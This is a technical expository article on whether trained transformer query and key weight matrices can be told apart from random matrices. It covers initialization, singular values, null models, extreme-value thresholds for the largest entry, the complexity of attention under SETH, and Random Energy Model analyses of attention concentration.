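# Do trained query and key weights differ from random matrices?

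## What would it mean for query and key weights to be random?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. Some layers of a transformer process each piece of text separately, while others, called attention layers, carry information from one piece to another. Two sets of learned numbers, the query weights and the key weights, determine which pieces an attention layer draws on.

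A random-number generator fills the query and key matrices before training, and training then adjusts the entries to improve the model's predictions. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) compared the weight matrices of trained networks with theoretical predictions for purely random matrices, and could distinguish only a small part of each matrix from noise. Whether the same holds for the query and key weights of language models depends on what "random" means and on which of several similarly named matrices one tests.

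### One attention head

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of d numbers. The value of d is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in Llama 3 8B.

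The vector of token i is xᵢ, a row of d numbers. The head multiplies it by a matrix W_Q to get a shorter vector, the query qᵢ = xᵢW_Q, and by a second matrix W_K to get the key kᵢ = xᵢW_K. Both matrices have d rows and d_h columns, where d_h is often 64 or 128. The score of the pair (i, j) determines how much token i draws on token j. To compute it, the head takes the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) and divides by √d_h, which keeps the score from growing with the number of entries in the vectors.

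The softmax function then turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In models that generate text, a token receives weights only for itself and earlier tokens. The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and passes the result on.

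Together, these steps give a pair the score xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d_h, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The score depends on the two weight matrices only through the query-key product, W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use this to analyse heads without queries and keys in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, though they write tokens as columns, so their product is W_QᵀW_K. The product is also better defined than its factors, because multiplying W_Q by any invertible d_h × d_h matrix and W_K by the inverse of that matrix's transpose can change every entry of both without changing any score. This holds exactly only if we ignore bias terms and position encoding. Llama models, for instance, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text.

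A head therefore involves five objects, of which two stay fixed after training and three change with every text.

| Object | Size in GPT-2 small, for a text of 1,000 tokens | Depends on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key weights, W_Q and W_K | 768 × 64 each | No |
| Query-key product, W_QK | 768 × 768 | No |
| Queries and keys, Q and K | 1,000 × 64 each | Yes |
| Scores, QKᵀ/√d_h | 1,000 × 1,000 | Yes |
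| Attention matrix, the softmax of the scores | 1,000 × 1,000 | Yes |

Published papers use these names inconsistently. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) calls W_Q the "Query matrix". *Support Basis* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2025) uses "query and key matrices" for Q and K, which have one row for each token of the text, and "attention matrix" for the matrix before its rows are divided by their totals. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (Dinan, Yaida and Zhang, 2023) uses a capital Q for the weights and a small q for the queries. A claim that the entries of "the query matrix" look Gaussian may therefore be about the weights W_Q or the token queries Q, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Each entry of Q is a sum of d products of a weight and an entry of a token vector, so it can be huge because the token vector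 is huge, even when W_Q is unremarkable.

A transformer's attention can be non-random even when its query and key weights are random. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer whose W_Q and W_K stayed frozen at their random starting values while the rest of the network learned, and another in which a fixed random matrix replaced the attention matrix. The task was to look up the partner of a given symbol in a list of up to 30 pairs. An ordinary transformer scored 100%, the one with frozen query and key weights 97%, and the one with fixed random attention 11%. Attention in the frozen model is not random because training the rest of the network shapes the token vectors that W_Q and W_K act on.

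### How the weights start out

Developers draw the starting values independently from a single distribution with mean zero, so each matrix's entries are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Dinan and colleagues list the usual choices as normal (Gaussian), truncated normal and uniform. They derive that the variance of query and key weights should be proportional to 1/d, where d is the model's width, so that signals don't explode or vanish as models get wider.

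Practice follows this only in part. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the GPT-2 recipe as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.02. According to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), Hugging Face's software uses the same default for newer architectures, including Qwen 3.5. Other recent recipes make σ depend on the model's width d. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses σ = √(2/(5d)) and discards any draw more than three standard deviations from zero. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) uses σ = 0.5/√d with the same cutoff. At a width of 7,168, this gives about 0.006, the value used for DeepSeek-V3. Linear layers in PyTorch, a neural network library, default to a uniform draw between −1/√d and 1/√d when the input has d entries.

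| Recipe | Standard deviation | At d = 768 | At d = 4,096 | Largest possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | no limit |
| Truncated Gaussian | √(2/(5d)) before the cut | 0.023 | 0.0099 | 3σ |
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.5/√d before the cut | 0.018 | 0.0078 | 3σ |
| Uniform | 1/√(3d) | 0.021 | 0.0090 | about 1.7σ |

At the width of GPT-2 small, the initialization recipes give entries nearly the same spread but differ in the extremes, which matters for any test based on unusually large entries. One head's W_Q has 49,152 entries, and a Gaussian matrix of that size contains about three beyond 4σ by chance. The truncated and uniform recipes cannot produce such an entry at the start, so finding even one after training proves that training changed it.

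### Singular values

A histogram of a matrix's entries shows their sizes but not their positions. Singular values depend on both, and they measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged. It therefore turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse whose half-axes have lengths 3 and 1, which are the matrix's singular values.

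Now rearrange the same four numbers into the rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). This matrix flattens the circle into a line segment that reaches √10, or about 3.16, on either side of the centre. Its singular values are 3.16 and 0. Nothing that looks at the entries one at a time could tell the two matrices apart. (The squares of the singular values add up to 10 in both cases, as they must, since that total equals the sum of the squared entries.)

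A 768 × 64 matrix has 64 singular values, each with an input direction and an output direction. If a few values are much larger than the rest, the matrix responds mainly to a few directions in the token vectors. The singular values do not specify those directions, so two matrices with the same singular values can respond to entirely different features of the text.

### Random compared with what?

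Statisticians compare the thing under study with a null model, a random object that matches it in some chosen features and has no other structure. Several null models are reasonable for a weight matrix, and each suits a different question.

One test is whether the weights have changed from their initial values. This requires a saved copy of the untrained model, and it doesn't show whether the weights have a pattern. Halving every entry of a Gaussian matrix changes all of them, but the result is still Gaussian noise. Training can also shift each entry by a small fraction of σ in a coordinated way, which keeps the matrix close to its initial values but detectably changes its singular values.

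More often, researchers ask whether a trained matrix is distinguishable from *some* i.i.d. matrix. They usually give the null model the trained matrix's variance rather than the initialization's, so a change of scale alone doesn't count as a departure from randomness. Staats and colleagues match the variance because regularization, a pressure toward small weights during training, has strongly affected some of the Llama matrices they study. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) stays closer to the initialization. It derives the shape of the distribution of entry sizes under Gaussian initialization and attributes any other shape to training.

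Both questions can be asked about the same weights. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) split weight matrices into signs and magnitudes. They took square blocks from the sign matrices of three pretrained networks, including the language model TinyLlama, and compared their singular values with those of matrices filled by fair coin flips. The two distributions were nearly the same. They then trained a transformer from scratch and counted how many weights ended with a different sign from the one they started with. If training had redrawn the signs at random, about half would have differed, but the share stayed well below that. This suggests the signs look random largely because most of them are unchanged from their random initialization. These results cover weight matrices in general, not query and key weights specifically, and only the sign of each entry.

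The magnitudes are harder to judge. They would compress well even if the weights were random, because they are never negative. In a purely Gaussian matrix, replacing every magnitude with the average magnitude accounts for about 64% of the sum of squares. Sakai and Ichikawa find that magnitudes are much easier to compress than signs, but without a null model for the magnitudes, this gap doesn't measure learned structure.

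A third comparison is with a shuffled copy of the trained matrix. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) describes the procedure, which flattens the matrix into a list, permutes the list at random, and reshapes it into a matrix of the original shape. The copy has the same entries, so any difference in singular values must come from how the entries are arranged. In an example from *SETOL* (2025), a layer with a long tail of large singular values loses the tail when shuffled, and the remaining spectrum matches the prediction for an i.i.d. matrix. Occasionally a shuffled copy still has a singular value too large to be noise. A few very large entries or a mean well away from zero can cause this, but the arrangement of the entries cannot.

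Shuffling is a severe null model because it removes uninteresting patterns as well as fine ones. If one head in a layer ends training with generally larger weights than another, shuffling across the whole layer mixes the two heads' weights. The original will then differ from the shuffled copy even if the weights within each head are pure noise.

The query-key product needs its own null model because it is not an i.i.d. matrix even before training. Each entry is a sum of d_h products of random numbers. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post, reports simulations in which these entries are almost exactly Gaussian at realistic sizes, so a plain Gaussian is an adequate null for a histogram. A full matrix of independent entries is the wrong null for singular values, because at most 64 of the product's 768 singular values in GPT-2 small can be nonzero, whatever the weights.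 The product also has to be tested separately from its factors. If W_K were an exact copy of a random W_Q, each matrix would pass a test for randomness, but the head would still favour tokens whose vectors resemble that of the attending token.

None of these comparisons can prove that a matrix contains nothing learned. An encrypted message carries information but still passes tests for randomness, so a pass shows only that the particular statistic detected no structure. Thamm and colleagues take agreement with random-matrix predictions as a sign that most singular values hold no information specific to the network, which is a natural but unproven reading.

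### Tests that need only the weights

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, mostly run a model on chosen inputs and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) points out that this requires data, often a great deal of it. A more serious limit, which *Weight Oracles* (2026) stresses, is that such methods can miss a hidden behaviour unless someone already knows which inputs trigger it. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase leaves no trace in the activations for ordinary text, whereas the weights are available in full whatever the input.

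Reading the weights directly is slow, though. Combining a head's W_QK with the vectors of a 50,000-word vocabulary gives a table of 2.5 billion scores, one for each pair of tokens. Testing the weights against a null model can narrow the search to the layers, heads or directions that noise does not explain. Staats and colleagues used this approach to locate the critical parts of three transformers from the weights alone, and only then checked the result against activations and performance.

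The tests fall into three kinds. Tests on entries compare the histogram, or the few largest entries, with what chance would produce. For N Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, the largest should be near σ√(2 log N). Tests on singular values compare them with the range that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for a large i.i.d. matrix. Tests on behaviour delete or freeze part of the weights and measure how much worse the model gets, so they require inputs, unlike the other two kinds.

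Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, combine all three. They compute singular values beyond the Marchenko-Pastur range for attention weights from 11 pretrained models and flag entries beyond 4σ. In four of the models, they also set selected entries or singular values to zero and rerun standard benchmarks. They treat the Marchenko-Pastur boundary as approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian matrices, and they do not assume that everything inside it is noise.

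## How large is the largest entry of a random matrix?

The largest entry of a random matrix tends to be larger when the matrix has more entries. A matrix of 100 Gaussian numbers is very unlikely to contain an entry five standard deviations from zero, but a matrix of 16 million usually contains several. A test on single entries therefore needs a threshold that grows with the number of entries, N. For independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, the threshold is about σ√(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm.

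### Where √(2 log N) comes from

Set σ to 1 for now. The derivation starts by bounding the chance that a single entry X exceeds a level t. For any positive s, X exceeds t exactly when e^(sX) exceeds e^(st). By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the average of e^(sX) divided by e^(st). For a standard Gaussian the average is e^(s²/2), so the bound is e^(s²/2 − st). It is smallest at s = t, which gives

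P(X > t) ≤ e^(−t²/2).

The next step uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With N entries,

P(largest entry > t) ≤ N e^(−t²/2).

The right-hand side equals 1 when t²/2 = log N, so t = √(2 log N). An entry exceeds t in absolute value if it is above t or below −t, so for the largest absolute value, 2N replaces N and the threshold becomes √(2 log 2N). The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove that, on average, the largest entry is at most √(2 log N) and the largest absolute value is at most √(2 log 2N).

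At the threshold, the bound is 1, so it gives no information. It falls quickly as t increases further: if t² = 2 log N + 2c, the chance of an entry larger than t is at most e^(−c).

For independent entries there is a matching lower bound. If p is the chance that one entry exceeds t, the chance that none of the N entries does is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). When t is slightly below the threshold, say 0.9√(2 log N), Np grows without limit as N increases, so the chance that no entry exceeds t goes to zero. Together with the upper bound, this means that the ratio of the largest entry to √(2 log N) tends to 1.

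### A worked example

A 4096 × 4096 matrix, the size of the query weights for all heads of one Llama 3 8B layer, has N = 16,777,216 entries. This gives √(2 log N) = 5.77, or 5.89 for absolute values. Both figures are too high. The bound e^(−t²/2) overstates the Gaussian tail, which for large t is close to e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)), about 14 times smaller at t = 5.5. Solving N e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)) = 1 instead gives, approximately,

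b = √(2 log N) − (log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N)).

The correction lowers 5.77 to 5.3. The average maximum is slightly higher than b, at about 5.4σ for the largest positive entry and 5.5σ for the largest in absolute value.

The correction to √(2 log N) shrinks so slowly that it matters at any realistic size. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculated that the largest of a million Gaussian numbers averages 4.86, while √(2 log N) gives 5.26. For 100 million numbers, the figures are 5.71 and 6.07. They recommend against using the simple formula unless the sample is "fantastically large". In their simulations, 60 of 10,000 Gaussian numbers had a real signal added. A cutoff at √(2 log N) found about 6 of the 60. Corrected cutoffs found up to 14, but also produced more false alarms.

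The largest entry also varies from one random matrix to the next. The chance that it is below b + x/√(2 log N) approaches exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, in which unusually large values are more common than unusually small ones. Because x is divided by √(2 log N), the maximum varies less as the matrix grows. Formulas in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) give the largest absolute entry of the 4096 × 4096 matrix a mean of 5.51σ and a standard deviation of 0.22σ.

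The Gumbel formula becomes accurate only slowly as the number of entries, N, grows. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, derive the size of its error and recall Hall's 1979 result that no choice of centring and scaling makes the error shrink faster than 1/log N. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of entries. In the worked example, the formula's probabilities are wrong by up to about three percentage points, which is tolerable near the centre of the distribution but not in the tail. *Sharp large deviation estimates for Gaussian extrema* (2025) points out that the true tail probabilities fall much faster than the formula predicts. The formula's probability for an entry beyond 8σ is about 13 times too high.

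A test can avoid the problem by using the exact expression 1 − (1 − p)^N for the chance that at least one of the N entries exceeds t in absolute value, where p is now the chance that a single entry does. For the 4096 × 4096 matrix, this chance drops to 1% at t = 6.2. An entry beyond 6.2σ is therefore good evidence against independent Gaussian entries, while one at 5.8σ is not.

### Entries that are not Gaussian or not independent

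The upper bound used only one fact about the Gaussian distribution, that the average of e^(sX) is at most e^(σ²s²/2). Mean-zero variables that satisfy this inequality for every s are called sub-Gaussian, and σ² is their "variance proxy". The bound σ√(2 log 2N) on the largest absolute entry therefore holds for all of them. The lower bound can fail, because a sub-Gaussian variable can have much thinner tails than a Gaussian.

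The upper bound can be loose. Uniform entries, for example, never exceed √3σ, or 1.73σ. Hoeffding's lemma, a general result for bounded variables, gives them a variance proxy of 3σ². The resulting bound for a 4096 × 4096 matrix is 10.2σ, about six times the largest value an entry can take.

The σ in a theorem about sub-Gaussian variables may not be the standard deviation. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (Fan and Tan, 2026), for example, defines sub-Gaussian variables by a tail bound with an unspecified constant c. Such a theorem shows that the maximum grows no faster than √(log N), but it doesn't give a number to compare with measured weights. Describing a trained matrix as "sub-Gaussian" isn't a meaningful finding by itself either. The matrix's entries are finite, so an entry picked at random, minus the matrix's mean, is bounded and therefore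 sub-Gaussian for some variance proxy. The important quantity is how far that proxy exceeds the actual variance.

The upper bound also holds when entries are dependent, because the union bound applies to any events. The lower bound can fail, because if every entry is a copy of one Gaussian number, the largest entry is that number, however big the matrix. Dependence does little to raise the maximum. DasGupta and colleagues cite a formula of Lai and Robbins for the dependence that makes the average maximum as large as possible, and in the worked example this dependence adds less than 0.1σ to the value for independent entries.

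Most results for intermediate cases concern Gaussian sequences whose correlation K(n) depends on the distance n between two terms. Berman showed in 1964 that the Gumbel limit still holds if K(n) log n tends to zero. Extending a theorem from the 1970s, Li and Muirhead (2026) prove in *The Maximum of a Strongly Correlated Gaussian Process* that the fluctuations of the maximum become Gaussian when correlations decay more slowly, and regularly enough. Roughly, a component shared by all the terms moves the whole sequence up or down by much more than the Gumbel fluctuations. The typical size of the maximum is less sensitive to correlation. According to *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (2018), its ratio to √(2 log N) tends to 1 under a much weaker condition than Berman's.

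A shift common to all entries of a weight matrix is easy to remove by subtracting the matrix's mean. Rows or heads that differ in scale are a more serious problem, because they can produce very large entries without any correlation.

### Light tails and heavy tails

Some distributions have much heavier tails than the Gaussian. For the Laplace distribution, the chance of exceeding t falls like e^(−t) rather than e^(−t²/2), so the largest of N entries grows like log N instead of √(log N). *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) gives a bound for a wider family of such variables. The bound has a √(log N) term and a log N term, and the log N term is the larger one when N is large.

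Student's t-distribution has an even heavier tail, though it approaches the Gaussian as its degrees of freedom, ν, increase. The probability of exceeding t falls like t^(−ν) for large t. Setting N t^(−ν) equal to a constant shows that the largest entry grows like N^(1/ν). For the Cauchy distribution (ν = 1), DasGupta and colleagues find that the median of the maximum grows in proportion to N.

Student-t entries are a realistic alternative to the Gaussian null model. In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted both distributions to the weights and activations of 30 neural networks and found that Student's t usually fitted better, most often with ν near 5. They treat a Gaussian as fitting equally well once ν exceeds roughly 10. The fits cover many kinds of weights, and query and key weights may not follow the same pattern.

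The table gives the median of the largest absolute entry for a matrix the size of one GPT-2 small head and for the 4096 × 4096 matrix, in units of each distribution's standard deviation.

| Distribution of the entries | Chance of exceeding tσ falls like | 768 × 64 | 4096 × 4096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | zero beyond 1.73σ | 1.7σ | 1.7σ |
| Gaussian | e^(−t²/2) | 4.3σ | 5.5σ |
| Laplace | e^(−√2·t) | 7.9σ | 12σ |
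| Student-t, ν = 5 | t^(−5) | 13σ | 42σ |

The larger matrix has 341 times as many entries, but its largest Gaussian entry is only 1.2σ bigger. Among a trillion Gaussian numbers, the largest would be about 7.2σ. The shape of the tail matters far more than the size of the matrix. At 4096 × 4096, changing the entries from Gaussian to Student-t raises the maximum from 5.5σ to 42σ. An entry of 12σ rules out independent Gaussian entries in a matrix of any practical size, but it is what Laplace entries would produce.

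### What it means to cross the threshold

The threshold of 5.8 applies to entries divided by their standard deviation, σ. In a 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix with σ = 0.02, the value used to initialize GPT-2, the largest entry is about 0.11. Comparing the raw weights with 5.8 would make a weight of 5 seem ordinary, although it lies 250 standard deviations from zero.

Researchers usually take σ from the trained matrix rather than the initialization, so a change of scale alone cannot cause a crossing. Donoho and Jin (2014) make a similar adjustment to gene data in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, because the test scores of genes with no effect need not follow the textbook distribution. Following Bradley Efron's advice, they standardize the scores using their measured mean and standard deviation. The drawback is that very large entries increase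 the measured σ, which makes them stand out less.

If the largest entry crosses the line, we can reject the null model of independent Gaussian entries with equal variance, but we can't tell which part of that model failed. Suppose the entries are independent and Gaussian, but 41 of the 4,096 rows have three times the standard deviation of the others. The largest entry will then be about 13σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole matrix. Yet no individual entry is meaningful, and a separate test on each row would find nothing unusual. Independent Student-t entries would also cross the line, even with no pattern in their arrangement.

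### Counting large entries instead

A test on the maximum uses only one entry out of millions. An alternative is to count how many entries exceed a fixed level. Donoho and Jin trace the reasoning to a story of John Tukey's, in which a young scientist runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey subtracted the expected count from the observed one and divided by the standard deviation of the count, which is √(Np(1 − p)) for N tests at level p. The result here is −0.43, and Tukey regarded values of 2 or more as significant.

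A Gaussian entry has about a 1 in 15,800 chance of lying beyond 4σ in either direction, so a 4096 × 4096 Gaussian matrix should contain about 1,063 such entries, give or take 33. With Student-t entries at ν = 5, the expected count is about 60,000, with a standard deviation of about 245, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. The maximum of the same Student-t matrix varies much more relative to its size, and falls between 36σ and 50σ in only half of such matrices.

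How useful the count is depends on the level. At 2σ the Student-t and Gaussian distributions are nearly indistinguishable, with 4.9% and 4.6% of entries beyond that level. At 6σ a Gaussian matrix of this size would usually have no entries beyond the level, so the count would be little better than the maximum. The earlier derivation shows that, on average, at most N^(1−q) of N Gaussian entries exceed σ√(2q log N). Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration*, use this bound with q = 0.2 to limit how many attention scores a faster algorithm has to compute.

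Counting can also detect departures too small to affect the maximum much. In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, about 1,000 of a million Gaussian numbers are shifted upward by 2σ. The shift raises the number above +4σ from about 32 to about 54. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on this count would detect the shift in about 96% of cases, compared with about 39% for a test on the maximum. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that for weak signals the most informative level is twice the size of the shift, or 4σ here. The size of the shift is normally unknown, so the higher criticism method calculates Tukey's statistic at many levels and takes the largest value.

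The probability theory is also more accurate for counts than for the largest entry. The number of entries above a high threshold nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of rare independent events. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) puts the error of this approximation at order (log N)/N, whereas the further steps to the Gumbel formula add errors of order 1/log N or larger.

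A count of large entries can reject the Gaussian null model, but it reveals no more than the maximum does about why the model failed. The positions of the large entries are more informative. Dewage and colleagues, who calculate σ over each whole matrix, look for large entries that line up along rows or columns. They put little weight on isolated entries beyond 4σ, because chance produces them in matrices this large. When entries tend to be large together in this way, the expected count stays the same but the count varies more, so the margin of error of 33 for a Gaussian matrix would be too small.

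## Why does √(log n) also govern attention scores and the cost of attention?

The extreme-value threshold σ√(2 log N) depends on N, the number of entries in a weight matrix, which doesn't change with the text. Two results about attention involve √(log n), where n is the number of tokens in the text (some papers write T or ℓ). The first result concerns how large the entries of the queries and keys can be before attention becomes slow to approximate. The second concerns how widely the scores can vary before a randomly initialized head draws on only a few tokens. Both share some mathematics with the extreme-value threshold, but neither tests whether weights are random.

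### Entry size and computing time

Computing attention directly means calculating all n² scores. For 100,000 tokens that is 10 billion scores per head, although with d_h = 64 the queries Q, the keys K and the values V contain only 6.4 million numbers each. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Alman and Song ask when an algorithm can approximate a head's output without calculating every score. They assume that d_h, the length of a query or key, grows in proportion to log n, and they divide the scores by d_h instead of the usual √d_h. The error they allow shrinks like a power of n. Whether such an algorithm exists then depends on B, an upper limit on the size of every entry of Q, K and V.

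If B grows more slowly than √(log n), their algorithm runs in almost linear time, n^(1+c), where c tends to zero as n grows. If B is a certain multiple of √(log n), no algorithm can run in time n^1.99 unless a well-known conjecture is false. The same is true for any other exponent below 2, though the multiple may differ. The theorem doesn't give values for these multiples, so unlike σ√(2 log N) it provides no number to compare with measured entries.

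The fast algorithm uses a technique called the polynomial method, which has four steps.

1. A score is a sum of d_h products divided by d_h. Each product is at most B² in size, so every score lies between −B² and B².
2. On this limited range, a polynomial of degree g can replace the exponential function in softmax with little error. The degree needed is of the order of B² or log n / log(log n / B²), whichever is larger. When B² grows more slowly than log n, so does g.
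3. A polynomial in a dot product splits into a query part and a key part. For vectors with two entries, (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)² is the dot product of (q₁², √2·q₁q₂, q₂²) and (k₁², √2·k₁k₂, k₂²). The n × n matrix of exponentials is therefore close to a product U₁U₂ᵀ, where U₁ and U₂ have n rows and r columns, one for each such term.
4. The algorithm multiplies U₂ᵀ by V first and the small result by U₁, so it never writes out an n × n matrix. The same trick, with a column of ones in place of V, gives the row totals that softmax divides by. The time is roughly proportional to n·r.

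When g grows more slowly than log n, r grows more slowly than any power of n, and the total time stays almost linear. When B is proportional to √(log n), g is proportional to log n and r can be a fixed power of n, so almost linear time is no longer guaranteed.

These results describe growth, and they are less encouraging at realistic sizes. With d_h = 64, a polynomial of degree 4 already has 814,385 terms, so on any text with fewer tokens, U₁ would have more columns than rows and calculating the scores directly would be faster.

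### Why larger entries make attention hard

The negative half of the result depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about k-SAT. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for m variables satisfies a list of conditions that involve k variables each. Trying every choice takes about 2^m steps. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)m) steps. SETH is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved it.

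SETH implies that finding an approximately closest pair between two sets of n binary vectors takes almost n² time, even when the vectors have length proportional to log n. Alman and Song turn one set into queries and the other into keys, so that the closest pairs get the highest scores. A fast algorithm for attention would then find close pairs quickly, contradicting SETH.

This works only if a single key can stand out among n. A key gets half of a query's attention if its score exceeds all the others by log(n − 1), which is 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. Scores between −B² and B² differ by at most 2B², so a gap that large requires B to be at least about √(½ log n). No key can receive more than e^(2B²)/n of the attention, so if B² is much smaller than log n, every query spreads its attention over many tokens.

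The union bound behind the extreme-value threshold similarly balances the number of entries N against the Gaussian factor e^(−t²/2), but the square roots arise for different reasons. The threshold has a root because solving for t undoes the square in the Gaussian exponent, while the root in Alman and Song's result comes from multiplying a query entry by a key entry to compute a score, where each entry can be as large as B.

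Their result also concerns the worst possible input. If Q and K consist of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the largest entry of Q is about √(2 log(n·d_h)), which is too large for the fast algorithm's guarantee to apply. But positive and negative products mostly cancel in each dot product, so when d_h grows in proportion to log n, the scores stay below a constant and the polynomial method still works. Conversely, highly structured learned queries satisfy the limit if their entries are small enough. Whether the entries of Q exceed √(log n) therefore doesn't show whether Q is random, let alone whether W_Q is.

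### Larger scores and coarser approximations

Limiting B amounts to requiring a high temperature, as Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*. Temperature divides the scores before softmax, so a high temperature makes the attention weights more even. Their algorithm works at any temperature if d_h stays constant as n grows. It ignores keys whose scores are more than about log(n/ε) below the highest score in the row, because together they have a negligible effect on the output when ε is small. The remaining scores lie in a narrow range, where a low-degree polynomial is accurate however large B is.

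The running time is n^(2−1/d_h) times powers of logarithms, so the saving over n² shrinks quickly as d_h increases. For d_h = 64 and a million tokens, the saving is a factor of n^(1/64), or only 1.24, before counting the logarithms. Large improvements are unlikely, because Gupta and colleagues also prove that under SETH, attention takes almost n² time if entries can be as large as a power of n, even when d_h grows far more slowly than log n.

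Alman and Song's negative result left a different kind of gap because it rules out only extremely accurate approximations. It does not rule out a linear-time algorithm whose error is always below n^(−100), which is exact for practical purposes. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) close the gap in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. They prove that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee an error below ½ for all inputs with values between 0 and 1, once d_h is proportional to log n and B to √(log n). Answering ½ every time already guarantees an error of at most ½.

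The proof adds dummy keys to the closest-pair construction. If a query has a close partner, that one key outweighs all the dummies and the output is near 1. Otherwise the dummies dominate and the output is near 0, so even a crude approximation can tell the two cases apart. The same limit applies to a model that is generating text, even if an algorithm can take any polynomial amount of time to prepare the keys and values before the next query arrives. A fast algorithm also cannot always find a small set of keys that receives most of the attention, even when a single key is certain to do so. These results don't rule out fast methods that do well on typical texts, but such methods must exploit some structure in the input.

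Haverbeck and colleagues note that dividing the scores by d_h or √d_h makes no difference to the theory, since rescaling the queries and keys compensates for it, but the choice does change the limit on their entries. When d_h is proportional to log n, the limit is √(log n) for division by d_h, (log n)^(1/4) for the usual division by √d_h, and a constant for no division, as in Gupta and colleagues' definition. In all three versions, attention becomes computationally hard when scores can reach the order of log n.

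### Attention as a Random Energy Model

The second result covers a random case instead of the worst case. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) studies a head at initialization, when each score for a given text is approximately Gaussian. Each row of attention weights is then a set of exponentials of approximately Gaussian numbers, divided by their sum. The Random Energy Model in statistical physics has the same form.

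Bernard Derrida introduced that model in 1981 to describe disordered materials. Each state of the material has a random Gaussian energy E, and the material is in that state with probability proportional to e^(−βE), where β is the inverse temperature. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of particles M, and the variance of the energy is proportional to M. In a row of attention, the n tokens take the place of the states, so log n takes the place of M. The natural variance for the scores is therefore proportional to log n. Giorlandino and Goldt set the scores' standard deviation to σ_a = β√(log n) by giving the entries of W_Q and W_K a variance of σ_a/d. In their model, token vectors, queries and keys all have d entries.

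Suppose first that the n scores in a row are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Ignoring slowly varying factors, about n·e^(−x²/2) of them lie near x standard deviations above zero. Each contributes e^(sx) to the row's total, so together they contribute

n·e^(sx − x²/2),

which is largest at x = s. But a row of n tokens contains scores only up to about x = √(2 log n), the extreme-value threshold. If s is smaller than this, many tokens have scores near the most important level and share the attention. If s is larger, no token has such a score, and the few highest-scoring tokens receive most of the attention. The critical standard deviation is therefore

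s = √(2 log n),

or 3.9 for a text of 2,048 tokens. In such a text, with s = 1, about two thirds of the attention goes to some 980 tokens. With s = 2, about 320 tokens share the same fraction.

Here √(2 log n) is the standard deviation of the scores, although the same formula also gives the approximate size of the largest of n standard Gaussian numbers. When the scores have this standard deviation, the largest is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero, or about 2 log n. Random scores therefore have to reach the order of log n before attention concentrates on a few tokens, as in the worst case.

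Real scores in a row are not independent, because they share a query and because token vectors can resemble each other. Let q be the average squared length of a token vector, divided by d, and let p be the average dot product of two different token vectors, also divided by d. Each score has variance σ_a²q², of which σ_a²qp comes from a component shared by the whole row. Softmax removes this component, since adding the same number to every score changes no weight. The remaining variance is σ_a²q(q − p). Setting its square root equal to √(2 log n) gives Giorlandino and Goldt's critical value,

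β_c = √(2/(q(q − p))).

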